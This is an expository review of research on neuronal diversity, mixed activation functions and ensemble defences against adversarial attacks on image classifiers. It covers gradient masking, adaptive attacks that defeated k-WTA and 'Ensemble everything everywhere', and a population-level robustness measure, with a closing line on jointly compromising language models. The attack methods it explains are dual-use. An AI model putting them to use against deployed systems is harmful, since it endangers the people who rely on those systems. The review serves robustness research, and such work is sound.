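Neurons in the cortex vary much more than the units of an ordinary network. Even neurons of the same type differ in how much input they need before they fire, how they reset afterwards and how long they retain an input, according to *Neural heterogeneity as a unifying mechanism for efficient learning*. A common model describes a neuron's voltage *U* as a leaky store:

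$$\tau\frac{dU}{dt}=-(U-U_0)+I$$

Here *I* is the input, *U*₀ is the resting voltage and τ is the time constant. When the input stops, the fraction of its effect that remains after time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). After 50 milliseconds, a neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds retains 8% of the effect, and one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds retains 61%. A layer with both kinds can respond to a brief click and still retain information over a whole syllable.

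Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, tested whether this variety helps spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. Each network had a layer of 128 interconnected neurons. The neurons' time constants started out either all the same or varied, and training either left them fixed or adjusted them along with the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

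| Time constants | Digits | Clothing | Gestures | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, fixed | 97.4 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
| Varied, fixed | 97.5 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| Same at first, then learned | 96.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 56.6 |
| Varied at first, then learned | 97.3 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 60.1 |

Variety added 10 or 11 points on the speech tasks, where timing carries much of the information, and nothing on the digit task, which came from still pictures. The clothing task also came from still pictures, but networks that started with identical time constants performed very erratically on it. Variety may have helped there mainly by making training more reliable.

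The comparison on spoken digits was fair in one important respect, because Perez-Nieves and colleagues searched for the best single time constant for the uniform network. Learning the time constants added only 0.23% more adjustable values. But an earlier uniform network with 1,024 neurons and data augmentation reached 83.2% on spoken digits, slightly more than the best varied network with 128 neurons. Variety therefore looks like a substitute for size that adds few adjustable values, and its advantage may shrink in large networks.

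The researchers also varied the firing thresholds and reset voltages, but this made no appreciable difference. In their model, changing these values does little more than rescale the voltage. Variety evidently helps only if it changes what the neurons can compute.

### Units that learn their own nonlinearity

In *Neuronal diversity can improve machine learning for physics and beyond*, Choudhary, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2022) let a network learn its own mixture of nonlinearities. They replaced each nonlinearity with a tiny network of 50 units that takes one number and outputs another. An inner loop trained the main network's weights, and an outer loop adjusted the tiny networks. The main experiments used two types of nonlinearity, each used by half of the layer's units. Both began as sine waves and developed into different curves.

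The main test used networks with a single hidden layer of 100 units on MNIST-1D, a much reduced version of the handwritten-digit task. Over 50 random starts, the mixed network was more accurate on average than networks made entirely of ReLU, tanh or sine units, or of either evolved type. A network with only one evolved type is a slightly weak baseline, because its function evolved as half of a pair, but this objection doesn't apply to the ReLU, tanh and sine networks.

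The mixture also did better than networks of sine units and networks with only one of the evolved types on three physics tasks. These were predicting an electrical oscillator, the orbits of stars in a galaxy, and a pendulum clock filmed on video.

To explain the gain, Choudhary and colleagues measured how many independent patterns the units' activity contained. If λₙ is the variance along the *n*th independent direction, the participation ratio is

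$$R=\frac{\big(\sum_n\lambda_n\big)^2}{\sum_n\lambda_n^2}$$

Two units that always respond in proportion to each other have all their variance in one direction, so *R* is 1. If the variance is split equally between two directions, *R* is 2. The mixed network had the highest average accuracy and the highest average ratio, which suggests its units duplicated one another less.

The evidence that mixing raises accuracy is fairly consistent, but it comes from small networks, and a gain on 100 units may not carry over to networks with millions. *SmartMixed* (2025), in which each unit selects its nonlinearity from a menu, still used ordinary handwritten digits and 18 small networks. The results of Teney and colleagues also suggest that images are among the less likely kinds of data to show a large gain.

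### Does variety help with noise?

"Robust" in the title of the spiking-network study mostly refers to learning. In one test, Perez-Nieves and colleagues chose the training settings for speech at normal speed, then trained and tested networks at other speeds. Networks with widely varied time constants did well at every speed, though they were slightly less accurate at the speed for which the settings were best. In another test, networks learned to reproduce a zebra finch's call. With settings chosen for 1,000 neurons, only the uniform networks failed at much larger sizes. Both tests measured tolerance of poor training settings, which is useful to an engineer but different from recognising a word through noise.

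In one test, they introduced a distribution shift by training networks on spoken digits at a range of speeds and testing them outside that range. On recordings slowed about fourfold, varied networks reached 47% accuracy, around 7 points more than uniform ones. Guessing would give 5%. They did not test added noise or attacks.

*HetSyn* (2025) cites earlier work in which differences between neurons made spiking networks more tolerant of noise. Adaptation can have a similar effect. In *Neuronal Self-Adaptation Enhances Capacity and Robustness of Representation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), neurons that regulate their own excitability gave the best accuracy at every noise level tested on CIFAR-100. Such neurons change over time but need not differ from one another, so when a more lifelike network tolerates noise better, variety among its neurons may not be the reason.

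Theory also gives a reason to doubt that more mixing always helps. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) analyses networks that randomly assign tanh to some units and Swish to others. It calculates whether a small difference between two inputs grows or shrinks from layer to layer. These changes compound in deep networks. A difference that grows by 10% per layer is 117 times as large after 50 layers, while one that shrinks by 10% per layer almost disappears. The analysis finds a sharp transition at a critical proportion of the two nonlinearities, so a slight change in the mixture could greatly alter how the network treats noise. The paper's simulations track signals through the layers but do not measure accuracy on noisy pictures.

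### Different units, different errors?

The idea that mixing makes errors independent is harder to support. A mixed network gives one answer, so its units don't make separate errors that could be independent. Errors can be independent only between whole networks, such as one with ReLU units and one with sine units. The participation ratio describes the units' activity, so it doesn't measure whether errors are independent. When Wald and colleagues made two networks' features almost completely dissimilar, the overlap in their errors fell only slightly.

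Neither Perez-Nieves and colleagues nor Choudhary and colleagues measured error consistency (κ). A suitable test would train networks with different nonlinearities on the same pictures, match their accuracy and compare their κ with that of networks that differ only in their starting weights.

### Smooth functions in adversarial training

Researchers have tested how nonlinearities affect attacks at a much more realistic scale, but mainly by replacing ReLU rather than mixing it with other nonlinearities. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where the input crosses zero, so a gradient calculated on one side can be misleading on the other. This matters especially in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to construct attacks and to update the weights.

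Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, replaced ReLU with smooth functions. One of them was parametric softplus, whose slope changes gradually:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, the slope is 0.27 at *x* = −0.1, 0.5 at zero and 0.73 at 0.1. To isolate the effect of the gradients, the researchers first kept ReLU to compute the network's output and used the softplus slope only for gradients during training. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step attacks and tested it with 200-step attacks at a budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last row uses SiLU, also called Swish, which multiplies *x* by an S-shaped curve.

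| Use of a smooth function | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Gradients for constructing attacks | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Gradients for updating weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both kinds of gradient | 68.9 | 36.9 |
| SiLU throughout the network | 69.7 | 42.3 |

Using parametric softplus throughout gave 38.7% under attack. Better gradients therefore explain part of the gain, but the function's shape matters too. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes that the function's sharpest curvature, measured by its maximum second derivative, is important. This fits SiLU's advantage over parametric softplus, since their maximums are 0.5 and 2.5 respectively. Ordinary softplus (α = 1) has a maximum of only 0.25 but did worse than SiLU, so gentler curvature isn't always better.

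Smooth activations helped less on CIFAR-10, where *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that Swish added only about one point and that other smooth functions did not help reliably. The paper notes that Xie and colleagues had trained with weak attacks. Smoothness may partly make up for a weak attack, which would explain the smaller gain in this second comparison.

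*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) found ReLU the best of eleven activation functions in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. But it tested them with a single-step attack, which can make ReLU look more robust than it is. When Xie and colleagues gave a single-step attack smoother gradients, accuracy fell from 48.7% to 48.0% in an adversarially trained ReLU network and from 16.9% to 12.9% in an ordinary one.

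A smooth function is also weak protection without adversarial training. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), which studied networks that rate image quality, found that replacing every ReLU with a smooth function raised robustness consistently, but not by enough to serve as a defence. The change sometimes made the ratings agree less with people's. Combining smooth functions with training-based defences worked better in some cases.

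### A nonlinearity designed to break the gradient

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) took the opposite approach and made the nonlinearity as abrupt as possible. Its function, *k*-WTA, keeps the *k* largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. Early versions of the idea came from models of competition between neurons.

Suppose two units have values of 5.00 and 4.99, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. With ReLU the result is 0.01. With *k*-WTA and *k* = 1, only the larger value is kept and the other is set to zero, so the result is 5. If a tiny change to the picture raises the second value to 5.01, the ReLU result becomes −0.01, while the *k*-WTA result jumps to −5.01. A deep *k*-WTA network has many such jumps close to every picture, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the network's output a short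 distance away. Xiao and colleagues intended these jumps to stop attackers from finding adversarial perturbations, and their networks beat ReLU networks under all the gradient-based attacks they tried.

The *k*-WTA defence masks gradients by design. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack estimated the average slope around each picture from 20,000 random perturbations, rather than using the gradient at a single point. Averaging smooths out the jumps and leaves the broader trend, which the attack then followed for 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained *k*-WTA network from the claimed 13.1% to 0%.

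Adversarial training didn't make the defence robust. The adaptive attack reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Because *k*-WTA also hid the network's weaknesses from the attacks used in training, the network was far less robust than adversarial training alone would have made it.

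## Does diversity protect against a deliberate attacker?

When three systems err independently, a majority vote makes fewer mistakes than any one of them, because few inputs cause two to fail at once. But an attacker who knows the weights of all three can search for a single change to an input that fools at least two of them. Researchers call this a joint attack. Independent errors on ordinary inputs are poor evidence that this search will be hard.

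### One change that fools two classifiers

Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, each multiply the pixel values by their own weights and add up the products. Each has one direction in which changing the picture lowers its score fastest, and the angle between the two directions is θ. If the picture is a distance *d* from where each classifier would change its answer, an attack on A has to move it just over *d* in A's direction. That brings the picture only about *d* cos θ closer to fooling B. At 90 degrees, cos θ is zero, so the attack doesn't change B's score.

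But the attacker can also move the picture in a direction halfway between the two. That fools both classifiers at a distance of

$$\frac{d}{\cos(\theta/2)}$$

At 90 degrees this is 1.41*d*, so a single change 41% larger than the one needed to fool A alone fools both, even though an attack on only one never transfers to the other. With *k* classifiers all at right angles to each other, the distance is *d*√*k*, so fooling ten takes a change only about three times as large as fooling one.

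The same two classifiers make completely independent errors on random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ at each pixel value, and *d* is 2σ. Noise then fools each classifier 2.3% of the time, and both together 0.05% of the time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the total size of this noise is typically about 55σ. The joint attack needs a total size of only 2.8σ, about a twentieth of that.

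Angles above 90 degrees between two classifiers would give more protection, and if the classifiers pointed in opposite directions, no change to the input could fool both. But two accurate classifiers can't point in opposite directions, because both scores have to rise with the evidence for the right answer.

Real networks often share much more than that. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws on earlier research into "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to people and change easily. Networks trained separately on the same pictures tend to learn similar non-robust features. This would explain why attacks transfer so often, and it makes a joint attack easier, because a change that removes a shared pattern works against every network that relies on it.

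Simply averaging several networks gives little protection. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Their average was more robust than a single network at every attack budget, but its accuracy still fell to about zero at the standard budget of 8/255. *Multi-attacks* (2023) found that larger ensembles are harder to fool on many pictures with the same perturbation, but an attacker can normally make a new perturbation for each picture.

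Combining different kinds of defence has not worked reliably either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested two defences whose parts were designed to work together and a third that combined three unrelated ones. An adaptive attacker fooled all three with small changes. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam, including ensembles that mixed neural networks with decision trees. The mixed ensembles did not guarantee more robustness against adaptive attackers. The data were not pictures or sounds, but the result is a reason not to assume that different algorithms have different weaknesses.

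### Training networks to have different weaknesses

Several methods train the members of an ensemble to differ in ways that should hinder an attacker. ADP, from 2019, encourages members to agree on the right label but rank the wrong ones differently. For a picture of a dog, one network might rank "cat" second and another "horse". An attack that pushes each network towards its second-ranked label would then produce conflicting errors instead of a majority for one wrong label.

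GAL, from the same year, concerns the direction of attack. If *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are the gradients of two networks' losses with respect to the pixels, the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos\theta_{ij}=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

GAL lowers this value during training, which widens the angle in the example of A and B. But a real network's gradient changes from point to point, so two networks can have very different gradients at the original picture and similar ones a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) therefore also trains the networks to be smooth, so that their gradients change slowly, and reports that this reduced transfer between members.

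DVERGE concerns the features that make each network vulnerable. Suppose *x* is a picture of a dog and *x*ₛ a picture of a ship. The method searches for a picture *z* that still looks like the ship but produces nearly the same activity as the dog in a hidden layer of network *i*:

$$x'=\arg\min_z \big\|f_i^{\,l}(z)-f_i^{\,l}(x)\big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where *f*ᵢˡ is the activity in layer *l*. It then trains the other networks to label the result "ship", which discourages them from relying on the features that misled network *i*. Every network takes its turn as the source. Ordinary adversarial training removes a network's own weaknesses, whereas DVERGE lets each network keep some, provided the others don't share them. This is meant to preserve accuracy on unaltered pictures.

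DVERGE worked very well by its own measure. Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked one member at a time. Only 3–6% of the perturbations that fooled one DVERGE network also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP and over 80% between two of the three GAL networks.

A low rate of transfer doesn't rule out a joint attack, as A and B show. Yang and colleagues concede that DVERGE's robustness is "still quite low" when the attacker knows the weights of the whole ensemble. DVERGE did better than the other methods when the attacker had to prepare perturbations on other ensembles. The test was demanding because a picture counted as correct only if the ensemble withstood all 30 attacks on it. Diversity can therefore protect a system whose weights are secret, although attackers can sometimes learn a lot about a hidden network from its answers.

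### What stronger tests left

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* defeated thirteen published defences, and no single method of attack would have worked against all of them. Yang and colleagues cite it to support their view that ensembles trained by the earlier diversity methods remain highly vulnerable.

Later researchers have mostly combined diversity with adversarial training. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared their own method, CEAT, with adversarially trained versions of all four methods. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the attack.

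| Method | What it changes | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Ranking of wrong labels | 84.2 | 36.1 |
| GAL | Gradient directions | 79.6 | 34.7 |
| TRS | Gradient directions and smoothness | 80.4 | 39.1 |
| DVERGE | Vulnerable features | 85.4 | 44.3 |
| CEAT | Attention to disputed pictures | 85.7 | 51.8 |

A single small network trained adversarially with AWP scored 50.1%. The comparison is rough because the networks and training differed, but it doesn't suggest that ADP, GAL, TRS or DVERGE adds much to good adversarial training. CEAT did best, although it doesn't push its members apart. When two members disagree about an attacked picture, CEAT gives that picture more weight in training a third, whose vote may decide the outcome. These are the developers' own results, and nobody designed an adaptive attack for each method, so the true figures could be lower.

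Another approach gives the members different tasks. In an ensemble with error-correcting output codes, each category has a string of zeros and ones, and each network learns to predict part of the string. One network might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another separates cats, trucks and birds. The ensemble chooses the category whose string is closest to the combined predictions, so a few wrong digits need not change the answer. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, report that these ensembles were more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ones, and that adversarial training made them more robust still. They also note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to such attacks.

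A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each input, so the attacker can't know which network will process it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that the reported gains in robustness gave a false sense of security, and that an attack better suited to these ensembles was much more effective. The attacker doesn't need to predict the choice if the same perturbation works on most members.

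### Smoother networks can be more alike

Smoothness has a drawback in ensembles, although it helps protect each network on its own. A network is smoother if its scores change less for the same change to a picture. Suppose the right label leads by 1 point, and a change of size *d* can reduce that lead by at most *L* × *d* points. Then no change smaller than 1/*L* can alter the answer. Lowering *L* from 10 to 2 raises this safe distance from 0.1 to 0.5.

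In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) found that smoother networks were individually more robust, but that an attack on one was more likely to fool another, so an ensemble gained less from smoothness than its members did. One plausible reason is that a smooth network can't use patterns that vary sharply from one picture to the next, which leaves separately trained networks fewer different ways to fit the same data.

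This is compatible with the theory behind TRS, in which low transfer requires different gradients as well as smoothness. If two smooth networks have similar gradients at a picture, their gradients will also be similar nearby and attacks will transfer easily, whereas smoothness preserves the difference if their gradients differ. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's remedy, LOTOS, therefore keeps the networks smooth but trains their matching layers to respond most strongly to different directions of change.

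### Eye movements and votes across layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined diversity with an idea from biology. Human eyes constantly make tiny movements, which shift the image on the retina by at least about the width of the smallest detail the eye can resolve. The usual explanation is that they stop the image from fading. Larger movements bring an object in and out of the sharp centre of vision, so the brain receives it at different levels of blur and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that this variation also makes vision more robust.

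Their network imitates it by receiving several versions of a picture at once. For CIFAR-10, software shrinks each picture from 32 pixels wide to 16, 8 and 4, and enlarges the small versions again. If *r* is the reduced width, each version is

$$x_r=\mathrm{enlarge}\big(\mathrm{shrink}_r(x)+n_1\big)+n_2$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are random noise. The software also shifts each version by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The network receives all four as one input with twelve colour channels instead of three.

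The other source of diversity is inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on each layer of a ResNet-152 and attacked the network's final answer. The attack fooled the classifiers on the last layers, but those on most earlier layers still predicted the right label. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on middle or late ones. The researchers therefore combined the classifiers' predictions by voting, which they call a self-ensemble.

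Averaging the votes would allow one very confident layer to outweigh the rest. Suppose three layers each give "dog" a score of 2, while their scores for "ship" are 0, 0 and 9. The average favours "ship" by 3 to 2. Fort and Lakshminarayanan use a rule called CrossMax instead:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores. The scores for "dog" become 0, 0 and −7, and those for "ship" become −2, −2 and 0.
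2. Subtract each label's highest remaining score from all scores for that label. Here both are already 0, so nothing changes.
3. Take the middle score for each label, or the third highest when there are many layers. "Dog" now wins by 0 to −2.

An attacker has to mislead several layers at once to fool this rule. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that the best version, which combined three self-ensembles, classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 48% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly under AutoAttack. They reported 78% and 51% after light adversarial training. The best results on the public leaderboard at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%, which required heavy adversarial training.

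The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 pictures, so chance alone could shift them by about eight points. When the researchers used CrossMax to combine ten ordinary networks, accuracy under a weaker attack was 22%. It was 4% without CrossMax's two subtractions and zero with the subtractions in the opposite order. The networks were the same each time, so the difference came from the rule for combining them. Either the rule made good use of the networks' diversity or it obstructed the attack, an effect called gradient masking. This ambiguity should have made the researchers cautious, but they concluded from a similar comparison on the full system that gradient masking was very unlikely.

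### How much robustness was left?

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. To test whether the original attack was strong enough, they retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial perturbation within the budget. The original attack found one for only 60% of pictures, so its failures were not good evidence of robustness.

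In their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average while searching for a perturbation, then used that perturbation on the real defence. They also averaged gradients over many random versions of each picture, as Dapello and colleagues did with VOneNet. The table shows how accuracy, in percent, fell as they improved the attack with the budget fixed at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
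|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, prepared without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Plus averaging over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Plus more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of two adaptive attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

These networks came from the publicly released code, which produces a somewhat weaker defence than the one behind the 72% figure. Even so, most of the robustness AutoAttack had measured disappeared. The remaining accuracy is higher than the near-zero accuracy of ten averaged networks, but far lower than adversarial training achieves. Because the attack targeted the complete defence, we can't tell whether the remaining robustness comes from the multiple resolutions, the noise or the votes across layers.

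The first version of this re-test wrongly reported that accuracy fell almost to zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes how he found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues corrected it, and they now save the attacked pictures and check them with a separate program.

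Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, within the proper budget, and measured an accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He calls the figure preliminary. It comes from the defence's own designer, and a better attack could lower it. Even if it holds, it is less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

The claim that attacks on the network look meaningful held up better than the claim that the network is robust. Attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed very large changes to pictures, attacks on their network divided a pear into two apples and turned an elephant into a green, spiky dinosaur. Attacks that started from a plain grey image produced recognisable objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a network whose attacks look meaningful to people will also be robust. Their own defence is strong evidence against this,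 since Zhang and colleagues confirmed that its gradients follow features people recognise but found little robustness. At the standard budget, some, but not all, of the successful perturbations looked meaningful.

Fort argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the defence, because they also change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience a picture of a house that he had altered so that the network labelled it a "road", and one of the sea altered so that it was labelled a "mountain". Most people chose the same labels as the network. This is thin evidence, because he selected the two pictures, gave people a short list of answers and didn't report how people labelled the originals. Many CIFAR pictures are also so small that they are hard to recognise even when unaltered. A proper test would show people a random sample of attacked and unaltered pictures.

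Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used several resolutions to turn ordinary classifiers and CLIP into simple image generators, building each picture as a sum of coarse and fine changes. Perturbations built this way fooled commercial vision-language models, so the technique, which was first used as a defence, also made attacks more transferable.

Eye movements may still help make vision robust, even though this defence failed. The network received four fixed versions of a tiny picture, while a person chooses where to look and gathers information over time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan speculate that attacks affect people mainly in brief glimpses because the brain then has only a few versions to work with. But Veerabadran and colleagues found that attacks had small effects even on people who could look for as long as they liked.

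### One decision or a whole population

Diversity can also exist between systems that decide separately. Suppose three carmakers each use a different network to read road signs. An altered sign that fools one network causes errors in that maker's cars, whereas if all three networks voted in each car, the sign would have to fool at least two of them to cause an error. Diversity between carmakers can stop one altered sign from fooling every car, but it doesn't protect any particular car.

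Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for populations. Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of different inputs that together fool a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. For *M* models and a share of 1 − δ, it is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac{1}{M}\,\min_V\Big\{|V| : \Big|\bigcup_{x'\in V}C(x')\Big|\ge(1-\delta)M\Big\}$$

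Here *V* is a set of altered copies of one original input, all within the attack budget, and *C*(*x*′) is the set of models that the copy *x*′ fools. Suppose there are 20 digit classifiers and the chosen share is 85%, or 17 of them. If one altered picture of a 7 fools 17 classifiers, SAR is 1/20 = 0.05. If fooling 17 takes five altered pictures, SAR is 5/20 = 0.25. If no set of pictures within the budget can fool 17, SAR is 1 by definition.

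The usual measures can miss this difference. Each of the 20 classifiers could be easy to fool whether SAR is 0.05 or 0.25. A transfer rate measures how widely a single perturbation transfers, but not how many more perturbations an attacker would need to fool the remaining classifiers.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They search for a picture that fools as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. With a target of 17 models, this estimate could be almost four times too high even if every search found the best possible picture, and a weak search adds further error. A varied pool could therefore look safer partly because the search missed pictures that fool more of its models, much as gradient masking makes a single network look robust.

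The researchers compared three pools of classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the first pool, the networks differed only in their starting weights. The second also varied the training data, augmentation and settings, and the third added different architectures. The third pool had a clearly higher SAR at a budget of 0.05 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) and kept its lead at larger budgets. The researchers describe the networks' individual robustness as similar, which matters because a pool of more robust networks would score higher even without more diversity.

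They then tested whether a common teacher makes different networks more alike. A ResNet-18 labelled 240,000 pictures of digits, and 20 networks from the most varied pool trained on its answers. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of them fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual networks barely changed. Testing each network separately would therefore have missed the shared weakness. The networks also trained on the same new pictures, so the shared data may explain part of the effect. Recognising handwritten digits is also a very easy task.

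In a pool of eight language models, training on answers from DeepSeek-R1 lowered the average number of inputs needed to compromise all eight from 5.4 to 4.1.
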